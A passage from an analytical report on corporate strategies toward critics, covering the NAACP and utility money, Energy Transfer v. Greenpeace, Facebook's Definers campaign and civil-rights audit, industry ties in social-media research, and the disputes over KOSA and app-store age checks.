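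On 1 April 2019 the national office published a warning to all its chapters, *Fossil Fueled Foolery*, which listed the industry's top ten "manipulation tactics". According to DeSmog's *NAACP Reveals Tactics Fossil Fuel Industry Uses to Manipulate Communities of Color* (2019), the office accused companies of trying to use the respect and authority of minority-led groups for their own ends. It also sent staff to talk to chapters, and in 2020 it urged them to stop taking money from power companies. Jacqueline Patterson, who led the environmental justice programme, looked for other sources of income for chapters that would lose this funding. Her search was probably as important as the warning, because Nweze knew that changing sides could cost her conference its funding.

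The response varied by state. The Illinois president said that energy companies typically gave her conference $5,000 to $10,000 a year, and denied that this influenced its work. Local branches there voted on what to support, and the Chicago branch helped close two coal plants in 2012. In California, where utilities had given about $180,000 over five years, the state conference sided with the utilities more consistently. The Indiana conference, by contrast, often advocated for clean energy, according to Energy News Network's *For Indiana NAACP, energy justice has long been a civil rights issue* (2020).

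The national office of the NAACP (2021) released a second edition of its warning, and Grist reports that it again named the co-opting of community leaders as a prominent tactic. Other organisations continued to accept utility money. In 2022 an Alabama Power official spoke at the Southern Christian Leadership Conference's annual gala and thanked Steele "for allowing us to be partners".

### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

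Greenpeace does not accept money from companies, so Energy Transfer could not have won it over with a grant. Energy Transfer built the Dakota Access Pipeline, which carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois and crosses the Missouri River near the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people joined the tribe in protests against the pipeline, some of which involved vandalism and clashes with police.

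Energy Transfer first sued Greenpeace in 2017, and in 2019 it filed the case that went to trial in a North Dakota state court. It accused Greenpeace of organising violent attacks and spreading false statements to sabotage the company's business. It also said that a publicity campaign that Greenpeace joined had added at least $300 million to construction costs, according to Michigan Public (2025). Greenpeace replied that Native American groups had led the protests and that only six of its employees had visited the camps. Sushma Raman, the interim head of Greenpeace USA, said in Inside Climate News' *What a $660 Million Verdict Means for Greenpeace and the Environmental Movement* that Indigenous leaders had asked Greenpeace for training in nonviolent protest. Greenpeace had also signed a petition with hundreds of other organisations.

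On 19 March 2025 a jury awarded Energy Transfer about $667 million. It found Greenpeace USA liable on almost every claim. It found two related organisations, Greenpeace International and Greenpeace Fund, liable for defamation and interfering with the company's business, but not for the protesters' actions on the ground.

Judge James Gion cut the total to about $345 million in October 2025. Steurer explains in *Judge slashes jury damages in Greenpeace case to $345 million* that Gion found some awards duplicated others, exceeded legal limits or had no legal basis. About $149 million of the remaining damages was for harm at the site, such as trespass and nuisance, and $143 million was for interference with the company's business. Damages for defamation fell from about $250 million to $50 million. Gion made the judgment final on 27 February 2026 and added 11% annual interest from the date of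 the verdict, as Steurer (2026) reports in *Judge finalizes order for Greenpeace to pay $345 million*. The interest comes to about $38 million a year.

Greenpeace asked for a new trial, partly because it thought the jury pool was biased. The local economy depends on energy, and many residents had bad memories of the protests. Lawyers who monitored the trial because they doubted it would be fair called the jury "patently biased". Gion rejected the request on 2 November 2026, noting that every juror had promised under oath to be impartial. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that Greenpeace will appeal to the state Supreme Court. Energy Transfer has said it will ask that court to restore the original awards for defamation and conspiracy.

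Greenpeace International has sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, where it is based. It argues that the American cases are SLAPPs ("strategic lawsuits against public participation"), which aim to wear critics down with legal costs. *Dutch Court Establishes Jurisdiction in the Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Case* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 an Amsterdam court agreed to hear the case. But in August, Gion ordered Greenpeace International to drop any claim that the North Dakota lawsuit lacks a legal basis. He also barred it from seeking compensation that would offset the verdict.

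Energy Transfer said the judgment would "send a clear signal to those who choose to deliberately break the laws". Greenpeace says the aim is to silence critics, and under the theory of organizational repression, the lawsuit is a way to isolate part of a movement. A company can have a sincere legal complaint and also want to frighten other protesters. The verdict supports the complaint, at least until the appeal, but provides little evidence about the motive.

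Whatever the motive, lawsuits like this can also hurt groups that never protest. In the privacy experiment, the firms' offers to the cooperative group depended on how much the confrontational group could spend on its campaign. If the confrontational group had to set aside $10 of its $20 for legal costs, each offer would fall from $65 to $50. A group that works only through partnerships therefore has a financial reason to defend the protesters' legal rights, even if it dislikes their methods.

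### How other groups responded to the verdict

The verdict does not seem to have split environmental groups in public. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Greenpeace Dakota Access Pipeline protests verdict* declared solidarity with Greenpeace and the tribe. Amnesty International (2025) called the verdict "devastating" for free speech and peaceful protest. Kate Cell (2025) of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in *Our Environmental Movement Outrageously SLAPPed in the Face* that it undermined tribal leadership. Her organization is better known for research than for protest, so support reached beyond confrontational groups.

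Several observers still expected the verdict to discourage protest. Jennifer Safstrom, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the potential for liability "will have a chilling effect". Raman feared that smaller groups without Greenpeace's money and lawyers would censor themselves. But when Inside Climate News asked her whether this had already happened, she pointed only to a few social media posts by people in the oil and gas business who welcomed the verdict.

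These are predictions, and the statements of solidarity do not refute them, because criticising a verdict carries little legal risk. Training protesters or signing a petition against a particular pipeline carries more, so a better test would be whether groups did less of either after March 2025, especially small groups that could not afford seven years in court.

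## Social media: Facebook and its critics, 2017–2020

Companies in the chemical and energy disputes usually worked with some critics and fought others, but in 2018 Facebook did both with the civil-rights group Color Of Change. While Facebook was negotiating with the group over an audit of how its platform affected minorities, a public-relations firm the company had hired tried to discredit the group by linking it to the billionaire George Soros. Two years later Color Of Change helped lead an advertising boycott of Facebook.

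### What the critics wanted

Civil-rights groups wanted Facebook to run its platform differently. In a letter to the company, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Color Of Change (2018) complained of discriminatory housing and job advertisements, posts meant to keep people of colour from voting, and leaked rules that protected white men from hate speech but not Black children. They asked for a public audit by outsiders and a senior executive to represent users.

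Opponents of monopoly wanted a smaller Facebook. In May 2018 the Open Markets Institute, Demand Progress and other groups launched the Freedom from Facebook campaign. According to Gizmodo, its demands were to split Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger into separate companies, make competing social networks work with one another, and write strong privacy rules.

Privacy advocates were angry that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the privacy agreement that Facebook had signed with it in 2011. Freedom from Facebook also called for enforcement, in a complaint that Common Dreams (2018) published. Researchers wanted data so they could study how the platform was affecting its users.

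These remedies could interfere with each other. A civil-rights executive at Facebook would have no authority over an independent Instagram. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how social media companies cut back the data that outsiders could collect after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. These restrictions gave users more privacy but also shut out people studying the platforms' harms.

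### Open Markets and New America

Until 2017 the Open Markets team, led by Barry Lynn, worked inside New America, a Washington think tank. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the fine.

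The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the report, *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, the statement disappeared from New America's website and reappeared a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his team had to leave, and in August she dismissed him.

In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for this "absolutely false". She wrote that Google already knew Open Markets' views, which the team had held for more than ten years. She said she had spent two months trying to make the team an independent organisation, and blamed Lynn for repeatedly ignoring New America's standards of openness and collegiality. A member of Lynn's team, writing in The Intercept (2017), noted that Slaughter had also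 tweeted that the newspaper's facts were "largely right" but its interpretation was wrong.

Emails published by New America and The Intercept (2017) do not settle why Lynn lost his job. He wrote that Slaughter had given Google's reaction as the reason, and she replied that she had repeatedly told him the opposite. A year earlier, Lynn was organising a conference on monopoly at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would speak. Slaughter hoped to expand New America's relationship with Google, and she told him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". The emails also mention that a Google employee asked for notice of the team's events or articles, but none shows Google asking New America to drop the team. Even so, the head of the think tank was already weighing a donor's likely reaction to her colleagues' work, and a donor has little need to complain when it can count on that.

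Open Markets became independent, which freed it from Google, and according to Lynn it took no money from for-profit companies. But it did take money from the Open Society Foundations, which Soros had founded, and Facebook's consultants could use that connection against it.

### Definers and the Soros document

Facebook hired Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm with Republican ties, in 2017. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's outgoing head of communications and policy, later explained that the company was under growing pressure from competitors that wanted the government to regulate it. *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (Schrage, 2018) describes the firm's work as press clippings, research, drafting messages and contacting reporters.

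In January 2018 Soros told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Facebook and Google were a "menace". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, emailed a staff member to ask whether Soros stood to profit from a fall in Facebook's share price, according to BuzzFeed News' *Sheryl Sandberg Emailed Staff To Conduct Research On Billionaire George Soros* (2018). Facebook said research on Soros had already begun by the time she sent the email. After Freedom from Facebook appeared, Schrage's team asked Definers to find out who was behind it, and Definers gave its findings to the press.

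BuzzFeed News' *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* (2018) includes one of these papers and calls it "largely innocuous". Definers wrote that nobody knew who was paying for the campaign's six-figure advertising budget, and that at least four of the campaign's member groups "receive funding or are aligned with George Soros". That wording is loose enough to be true, since Open Markets did receive money from Soros's foundation and "aligned with" could cover groups he had never funded.

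The suggestion that Soros was paying for the campaign itself seems to have been wrong. On 14 November 2018, the New York Times revealed Definers' work. The next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2018), David Magerman, a former hedge fund executive, said he had given the campaign $425,000 and knew of no other early donor. The Open Society Foundations and the campaign's spokesman both denied that Soros had funded it.

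The campaign had made Definers' job easier by refusing to name its donors. Sarah Miller of Open Markets had said earlier in the year that the secrecy was meant to protect them from Facebook. That worry is understandable, but Magerman said he had never tried to stay anonymous and that nobody had asked him. If the campaign had named him in May, reporters would have had less reason to look at Soros.

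Facebook's account of who knew about the work changed several times. Sandberg wrote on 15 November that she had not known Facebook had hired Definers. The following week she said she had received a few emails mentioning the firm, and later that month Facebook confirmed her email about Soros. Schrage took responsibility for hiring Definers and said he should have known how far its work had expanded. In a letter to the head of Soros's foundation, Facebook's board defended Sandberg, arguing that it made sense to look into the motives of someone who had called the company a menace (Fortune, 2018).

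This is better evidence of intent than the tobacco consultants' proposals, because the client, Facebook, admitted what it wanted. Schrage wrote that the papers were meant to show that the campaign "was not simply a spontaneous grassroots movement". That was a plan to discredit critics, but no published document shows that Facebook also hoped to turn civil-rights groups against the opponents of monopoly.

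### From Facebook's conduct to its critics' backers

Freedom from Facebook wanted people to discuss whether one company should own four major communication services, while Definers encouraged reporters to look into who was paying the people raising that question. The Washington Free Beacon's *Top Communications Union Joins Big-Budget Campaign Against Facebook* took the latter approach in July 2018. It reported that a large union had joined the campaign, but much of the article traces members' ties to Soros. One group counted as tied to him partly because it worked with a foundation that had received money from his foundation. Nobody has shown that Definers had anything to do with the article.

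This version of reframing lumped allies together, although reframing often divides them. Color Of Change and Open Markets wanted different things from Facebook, but anyone who saw both as fronts for Soros could ignore the difference. Rashad Robinson, the president of Color Of Change, objected in Common Dreams (2018) that Soros was only one of the group's many funders. He said the attack denied legitimacy to movements led by people of colour "by suggesting we have no agenda of our own".

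Asking about donors is fair. Members of the NAACP in Florida had good reason to ask about utility money, and critics of AI companies now face questions about their own backers. Knowing who funds a group helps people judge whether it means what it says, but does not show whether Facebook broke its 2011 privacy agreement. Facebook was also less open about its own giving. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* found that the American Edge Project, an advocacy coalition, received a single donation of $4 million between December 2019 and October 2020. Facebook had told the Washington Post that it was contributing, and the Tech Transparency Project infers that Facebook was the only donor.

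Singling out Soros was also dangerous because he was already the target of anti-Semitic conspiracy theories. In October 2018, someone sent a bomb to his home. Color Of Change blamed Facebook for encouraging such hatred, though nothing suggests that the bomber had seen Definers' work. Robinson said that his staff received death threats. Sandberg replied that nobody had intended to play into an anti-Semitic narrative.

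The exposure gave Color Of Change more bargaining power. On 29 November Sandberg met its leaders, apologised, and promised to publish an early report on the civil-rights audit by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Facebook to offer early look at parts of civil rights audit* (2018). She refused to dismiss the company's top policy executive, Joel Kaplan, and Facebook did not agree to release the research on its critics. This resembles the backlash Werner expects when a company pushes too hard, though the group won only one of its demands.

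### The civil-rights audit

Facebook had agreed to the audit at one of its ten meetings with Color Of Change in 2018, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union, began work that May with Megan Cacace, a partner in a civil-rights law firm, and they consulted more than 100 organisations. Facebook had announced the audit alongside a review of alleged bias against conservatives. The civil-rights groups resented the pairing because they thought it made civil rights look like one side of a partisan dispute.

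*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), the final report, describes a "seesaw of progress and setbacks". When the audit began, Facebook had not committed to publishing anything and its top managers were not involved. Murphy credits pressure from advocates with changing both. The table shows some of what the groups had obtained by July 2020 and what the auditors thought was missing.

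| Area | What Facebook did | What the auditors still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Widened its rules against voter suppression | A reading strict enough to remove President Trump's posts about postal voting |
| White nationalism | Banned explicit praise and support | A ban that also covers people who avoid the term |
| Leadership | Created a post of vice-president for civil rights | A team for that person from the start |
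| New products | Agreed to add civil-rights questions to some reviews, nearly all of them voluntary | Compulsory reviews of every product, with power to require changes |
| Biased algorithms | Set up a team to study the problem | Specific commitments |

In one of the most concrete gains, Facebook stopped advertisers in the United States from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. Murphy and Cacace count this among the results of the audit period, but Facebook agreed to it in March 2019 to settle lawsuits, so the groups that sued deserve much of the credit.

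The setbacks came from decisions by Facebook's leaders. In September 2019 the company said it would keep exempting politicians from fact-checking, although civil-rights groups had just told it that voter suppression was their biggest concern. In May 2020 it left up three posts by Trump that the auditors believed clearly broke its rules, two about voting and one they considered violent. The auditors protested, but as PBS notes, their recommendations were not binding and nobody was responsible for making Facebook follow them.

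The audit did not silence its best-known participants, although critics of cooperation might expect it to. In December 2018 more than 30 groups called for Sandberg and the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to give up their board seats, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MoveOn, a member of Freedom from Facebook, was among them, so the two sets of critics overlapped. In May 2019 Color Of Change urged shareholders not to re-elect Zuckerberg to the board. That summer it praised the second audit report but added that government regulation would still be necessary, and in September it hosted Sandberg at a five-hour meeting on civil rights in Atlanta.

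The effect on less prominent groups is harder to see. More than 100 organisations took part, and one that softened its criticism to keep its access would have left little evidence of doing so. Murphy writes that the groups promoted the audit as "less adversarial", and Facebook benefited from being able to point to the audit. But the talks also gave critics detailed findings that Facebook could not easily dismiss as partisan, because it had hired the auditors.

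### The Stop Hate for Profit boycott

On 17 June 2020 a coalition of nine organisations launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies not to advertise on Facebook or Instagram in July. The organisers included Color Of Change, the NAACP, the media-reform group Free Press, the browser maker Mozilla and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights organisation. In 2018 Facebook had contacted the league about a protest sign displayed by Facebook's critics, according to The New Republic's *Facebook accused critics of anti-Semitism while promoting George Soros conspiracy theories*.

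The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020) lists several of the demands:

- regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, with published results
- refunds for advertisers whose advertisements appeared beside content that Facebook later removed
- the removal of groups devoted to white supremacy, Holocaust denial, vaccine misinformation and similar causes
- an end to recommending hateful groups and content to users

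The campaign did not call for breaking up the company, which probably helped it recruit companies. Unilever could object to seeing its brands next to hate speech without taking a position on monopoly. By 7 July more than 1,000 companies, including Coca-Cola, Starbucks and Verizon, had paused their advertising. Green America puts the final number of pledges at over 1,200.

Murphy and Cacace attribute the boycott to civil-rights groups' frustration over Trump's posts and hate speech, and report that some groups were threatening to stop meeting Facebook. Timing probably mattered too. The auditors were about to publish their final report, so groups in the talks had less to lose by offending the company, and the presidential election was less than five months away. In the privacy experiment, two firms competed for an endorsement, but Facebook had no close rival seeking civil-rights groups' approval,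 so the groups could get a better offer only by threatening the company themselves.

The organisers met Zuckerberg and Sandberg on 7 July and said afterwards that the company was "not yet ready to address the vitriolic hate on their platform" (NAACP, *Statement from Stop Hate For Profit on Meeting with Facebook*, 2020). Zuckerberg had reportedly told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

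The boycott did little financial damage to Facebook. Its revenue for July to September 2020 rose 22% to $21.5 billion, according to Fortune (2020). Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) explains that most of the company's income comes from small businesses, so even 1,000 big brands could not do much damage. The boycott may still have cost Facebook some revenue. Suppose the boycotters normally bought 6% of Facebook's advertising, all of them stopped for one month of the three, and nobody took their place. Revenue for the quarter would then have been 2% lower than otherwise, and growth would have fallen from 24.5% to 22%. Facebook would have lost more than $400 million, but this would hardly have threatened a company growing that fast.

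Facebook made concessions that summer and autumn, but the boycott can explain only some of them. On 5 June, twelve days before the campaign began, Zuckerberg promised to reconsider the rules on voter suppression and incitement. On 26 June, during the campaign, he announced labels for posts about voting and limits on inflammatory advertisements. Later in the year Facebook banned Holocaust denial, which was close to one of the organisers' demands. Employees and elected officials were also protesting about Trump's posts, so nobody can say how much the advertisers' pressure contributed. Stop Hate for Profit called the July pause "a warning shot" and said many advertisers had promised to join future ones. If the boycott worked, it probably did so by embarrassing the company rather than by reducing its income.

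### Platform money and data in research

Researchers had less freedom to confront the company, because many of them needed its data. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors recount that members of Social Science One, a data-sharing programme, waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After several papers had come out, the members discovered that the data omitted nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Nothing indicates that Facebook did this on purpose. Researchers who tried to gather data without permission risked legal action, which Facebook threatened against New York University's Ad Observatory.

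For a large project on the 2020 election, Facebook gave selected academics access that nobody else had. The two academic leads already had ties to the company and had to choose their team from people who had worked with Social Science One. Facebook also had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how choices about method can favour a company. In one of the election experiments, leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant on its own but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested, so they did not count it as an effect. Yet Meta's own researchers had used a looser threshold when they reported that the platform improved well-being, and the voting result would have met that threshold. The correction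 was good practice, but the company's research did not apply the same standard to benefits and harms.

Industry ties are common in this field too, and readers often do not know about them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the articles contained any sign of such a tie. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About a third of the articles with academic editors had one with ties to these companies, and the journals disclosed none of the editors' ties.

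The researchers define a tie broadly, so having written a paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the later article is about Facebook. But they could see only public records, which missed most of the company funding that editors listed on their CVs, so the true share may well be higher. Only 21% of the authors had any ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of industry support.

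A company can influence research without anyone changing their findings for money. It can fund people who already study questions it likes, and the money then helps them publish more and become editors. Consistent with this, industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors cannot tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or picked researchers whose interests already suited them. Either way, these journals had published nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on how platforms work, which left critics of Facebook's design with less evidence.

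## Social media: the Kids Online Safety Act and app-store age checks

The groups behind the 2020 boycott agreed on a list of demands, but a bill about children soon divided Facebook's critics. In February 2022 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give social media platforms a legal duty to protect minors from harm. Parents' and child-safety groups supported the bill, but civil-liberties and LGBTQ groups feared that officials would use it to suppress lawful speech. Meanwhile Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, began promoting a different kind of law that would require Apple and Google to check children's ages.

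### The duty of care and the fear of censorship

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone, such as a shop's duty to customers who might slip on a wet floor. Social media companies had mostly avoided such duties because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects them from liability for what their users post. Parents who blamed Instagram or TikTok for a child's suicide or eating disorder therefore found it hard to sue.

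The 2022 bill would have required platforms to prevent and mitigate harms to minors from "materials on, or engagement with, the platform". These harms included self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse and "other matters" that endangered a minor's health. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general could have enforced it.

In November 2022 more than 90 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Fight for the Future and the LGBTQ media group GLAAD, signed a letter opposing the bill. They feared that an attorney general who thought information about gender transition harmed children could sue a platform for showing it. Platforms might then remove the material to avoid being sued. Suppose a forum for transgender teenagers earns a platform $10,000 a year, and the platform's lawyers estimate a 1%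 chance of a lawsuit that would cost $5 million. The expected cost is $50,000, so the platform would expect to save money by closing the forum, even though a lawsuit is unlikely.

Some of the bill's supporters made this fear more believable. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that keeping "trans content" away from children protected them. In an interview that year, Blackburn spoke of protecting children from "the transgender in this culture" shortly before she turned to the bill. Her office said the two subjects were separate.

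### What the amendments changed

The sponsors rewrote the duty of care twice before the Senate voted.

| Clause | 2022 bill | 2023 bill | February 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the duty covers | Material on the platform and minors' engagement with it | How the company designs and runs its products | "Design features", such as endless scrolling, notifications and personalised recommendations |
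| Mental-health harms | An open-ended list | Named conditions, including anxiety, depression and eating disorders | Much as in 2023 |
| Minors' own searches | No exemption | Platforms need not block what a minor deliberately looks for | As in 2023 |
| Who enforces the duty | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC alone |

After the February 2024 draft, seven LGBTQ organisations, including GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign and the Trevor Project, told Blumenthal that they would not oppose the bill. They said the changes had greatly reduced the risk that someone would misuse the bill against LGBTQ young people. This was not an endorsement, but it removed one of the strongest arguments against the bill for Democratic senators.

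The change in enforcement probably mattered most to these groups. If each of 50 attorneys general had a 1% chance of suing over the forum, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one suit would be about 40%. If only the FTC could sue, and it was equally unlikely to do so, the chance would be 1%. State attorneys general could still enforce other parts of the bill, such as its rules on parental tools, but those parts gave them less scope to object to particular content.

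The ACLU, EFF and Fight for the Future still opposed the bill. Their main objection was that a recommendation system is a "design feature" whose purpose is to choose content. A company can turn off autoplay for every video, but it can't make recommendations less likely to cause anxiety without deciding which videos cause anxiety. Fight for the Future wanted Congress to limit the duty to features that work the same way whatever the content. EFF also argued that platforms would have to find out who was a minor, which would push them towards checking everyone's age.

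Leaving enforcement to the FTC also meant placing a lot of trust in whoever controlled it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, and in July the agency held a workshop on the "dangers" of gender-affirming care for minors. Neither event proves that the FTC would have used KOSA against LGBTQ content, but both gave the groups that kept opposing the bill less reason to regret doing so. The seven groups that stopped opposing it had judged the clause under a different president.

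### The Senate vote and the House

On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, combined with a children's privacy measure, by 91 votes to 3. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no because he feared that a future administration would use it against information for gay and transgender young people. The other two no votes came from Republicans Rand Paul of Kentucky and Mike Lee of Utah.

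House Republican leaders said they could not bring up the Senate's version. Some conservatives, including anti-abortion activists, feared that an FTC under a Democratic president would treat their views as harmful to teenagers. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, which satisfied few people on either side. In December the sponsors worked with the social network X on new wording that barred the government from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the aim but still had concerns about free speech, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

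Progressives and conservatives made the same objection, but each was worried about enforcement by the other side's officials. Any such broad duty has this weakness, because nobody can know who will enforce it in ten years.

### Which companies opposed the bill

NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Meta and Google, campaigned against KOSA on free-speech and privacy grounds. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, but disclosure forms do not break spending down by bill or record which side a company took. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) includes a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg in the Capitol in March 2026, after a meeting in the Senate majority leader's office. This shows that Meta had access, but not what Zuckerberg asked for.

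Snap, which runs Snapchat, endorsed the bill in January 2024, breaking with NetChoice, and Microsoft and X followed. Apple endorsed a new version in May 2025. The duty was aimed at social media, so it would have affected Apple much less than Meta. Snap's support is more surprising, because the duty would have applied to its main product.

Because the speech objection helped the companies that opposed the bill, some child-safety campaigners have come to treat everyone who raises it as an ally of industry. In written testimony to Congress, Thayer (2025), who supports age-check laws, accused Big Tech of turning the First Amendment into "a sword to cut down laws they don't like". That fairly describes a trade association that sues over one state law after another, but it describes EFF and Fight for the Future poorly. Fight for the Future had campaigned for antitrust bills that Meta, Apple and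 Google opposed, and EFF objects to age checks even when Meta asks for them.

An industry can still amplify an objection that others hold sincerely. The ACLU and EFF had no practical way to stop NetChoice from repeating their objections.

### Making app stores check ages

In November 2023 Meta began a campaign for a federal law that would require app stores to get a parent's approval before a younger teenager downloads an app. It hired the polling firm Morning Consult, which found that 79% of parents wanted to approve downloads, preferably in one place, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported that Apple and Google already offered parental controls for downloads, though not in the form Meta wanted.

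Senator Lee, one of the three who had voted against KOSA, introduced the App Store Accountability Act in November 2024, and Representative John James, a Michigan Republican, followed in the House, according to the Heritage Foundation (2025), which supports the bill. Lee and James reintroduced it in May 2025. According to *App Store Accountability Act 2025*, a summary by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association, stores with more than five million American users would have to verify ages and get a parent's consent for every download or purchase by someone under 18. Penalties would run from $250 to $1,000 per user, so a store that failed to check a million children could owe $250 million to $1 billion.

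When a 13-year-old wants to download Instagram, the app store has to establish her age, find her parent, show the parent the app's age rating and get consent. Meta has to rate its app and use the age that the store sends it. If the girl gets through with a false age, the first question will be whether Apple or Google checked properly. If her parent agrees to the download, the law does not regulate what Instagram then recommends to her, whereas KOSA would have given Meta a duty over those recommendations.

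There is still a reasonable case for app-store age checks. A family whose child uses 40 apps would deal with one check instead of 40, and fewer companies would need to see anyone's passport. But as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder ...*, Google says the approach misses desktop computers, shared family devices and perhaps preinstalled apps. App stores would also have to check the ages of adults, including those who only want a weather app. Meta and Snap want the stores to be responsible, while Apple and Google want the apps to be. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Fortune notes that whoever is responsible risks many lawsuits and has to build a complicated system for handling minors' personal data.

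### The Digital Childhood Alliance

The leading advocate for app-store age-check laws is the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 child-advocacy groups, many of them conservative. The alliance wrote the model legislation behind the federal bill, according to *Proposed 'App Store Accountability' Act Would Force Apps and App Stores ...* in Daily Citizen, which is published by the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the alliance, citing three people familiar with the funding. *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy that quotes the Bloomberg report, adds that Meta asked new Instagram users only to enter a birthday and accept its terms. It argues that if Meta cared about parental consent, it could have asked for it without a law.

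A parent who had liked the alliance's message wrote in a Deseret News opinion article (2025) that they "almost fell for it" before learning that Meta was "quietly" paying the alliance. As with Chesapeake's gifts to the Sierra Club, secrecy made the money look worse than it might have if the alliance had announced it.

The report is good evidence that Meta paid, though it relies on unnamed people and gives no amount. It is weak evidence that Meta created the demand, because many of the bill's supporters had wanted parental consent for years and did not like Meta. The supporters listed by Representative John James's office include anti-trafficking organisations, Christian policy groups and a foundation named after a boy, Alexander Neville. Meta could achieve a good deal by helping such people pursue an aim they already had, provided it put the burden on Apple and Google.

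Meta's money also did not silence everyone who campaigned for the app-store laws. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a conservative-leaning campaign group, filed a court brief supporting the Texas version. In June 2026 it also held a briefing at which a law professor, Mary Graw Leary, accused social media companies of seeking "a radical legal position" that would free them from any duty to design safe products. No published evidence shows that a group dropped its support for KOSA in return for Meta's money. The money could still have shifted groups' attention, since staff who spend a year on app stores have less time to work on Instagram's recommendations, but that would be hard to detect.

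Apple also backs a group, the App Association, which ran advertisements in Texas, Alabama, Louisiana and Ohio claiming that pornography companies were behind the app-store bills. The adult industry's main lobby denied this. The record of a House subcommittee's December 2025 hearing on the federal bill includes both a letter from the App Association and a poll from the Digital Childhood Alliance (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The poll found that 88% of parents wanted app stores to require their approval, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Senator Mike Lee. Those parents could easily want a duty of care as well.

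### State laws and the courts

Utah passed the first app-store law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. California took a different approach. Google opposed its bill in July 2025, when legislators were expected to remove its parental consent requirement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Opposes California App-store Age-check* (2025). The final version lets whoever sets up a device state the user's age without proving it, and both Google and Meta backed it. The companies could agree once the bill's burden was small enough for all of them.

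The Texas law has gone furthest in court. It requires app stores to sort users into four age groups and was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members have included Apple, Google and Meta, sued over the law. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a youth advocacy group, sued separately. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law, comparing it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door.

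The Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law in late May and gave its reasons a week later in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Pitman had applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. The appeals court thought a weaker test applied because an app store proposes commercial transactions, even for free apps, since users provide their data in exchange. Under that test, Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. The court also cited a brief from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute about the dangers children face in apps.

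The law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes all compulsory online age checks, criticizes this reasoning in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*. He notes that governments, schools and churches also publish apps, often without selling anything or collecting data. His argument seems stronger than the court's on this point, since the order barely addresses apps that involve no payment. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in another Texas case, but Goldman reads that ruling as covering only material that is obscene for minors, and app stores also carry Bibles and newspapers.

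Goldman also notes that Apple and Google did not sue in their own names and complied as soon as the appeals court acted. He expects them to keep their new systems even if courts eventually strike down the law. If he is right, groups that share a company's argument have little reason to rely on its promise to fight for its users' speech.

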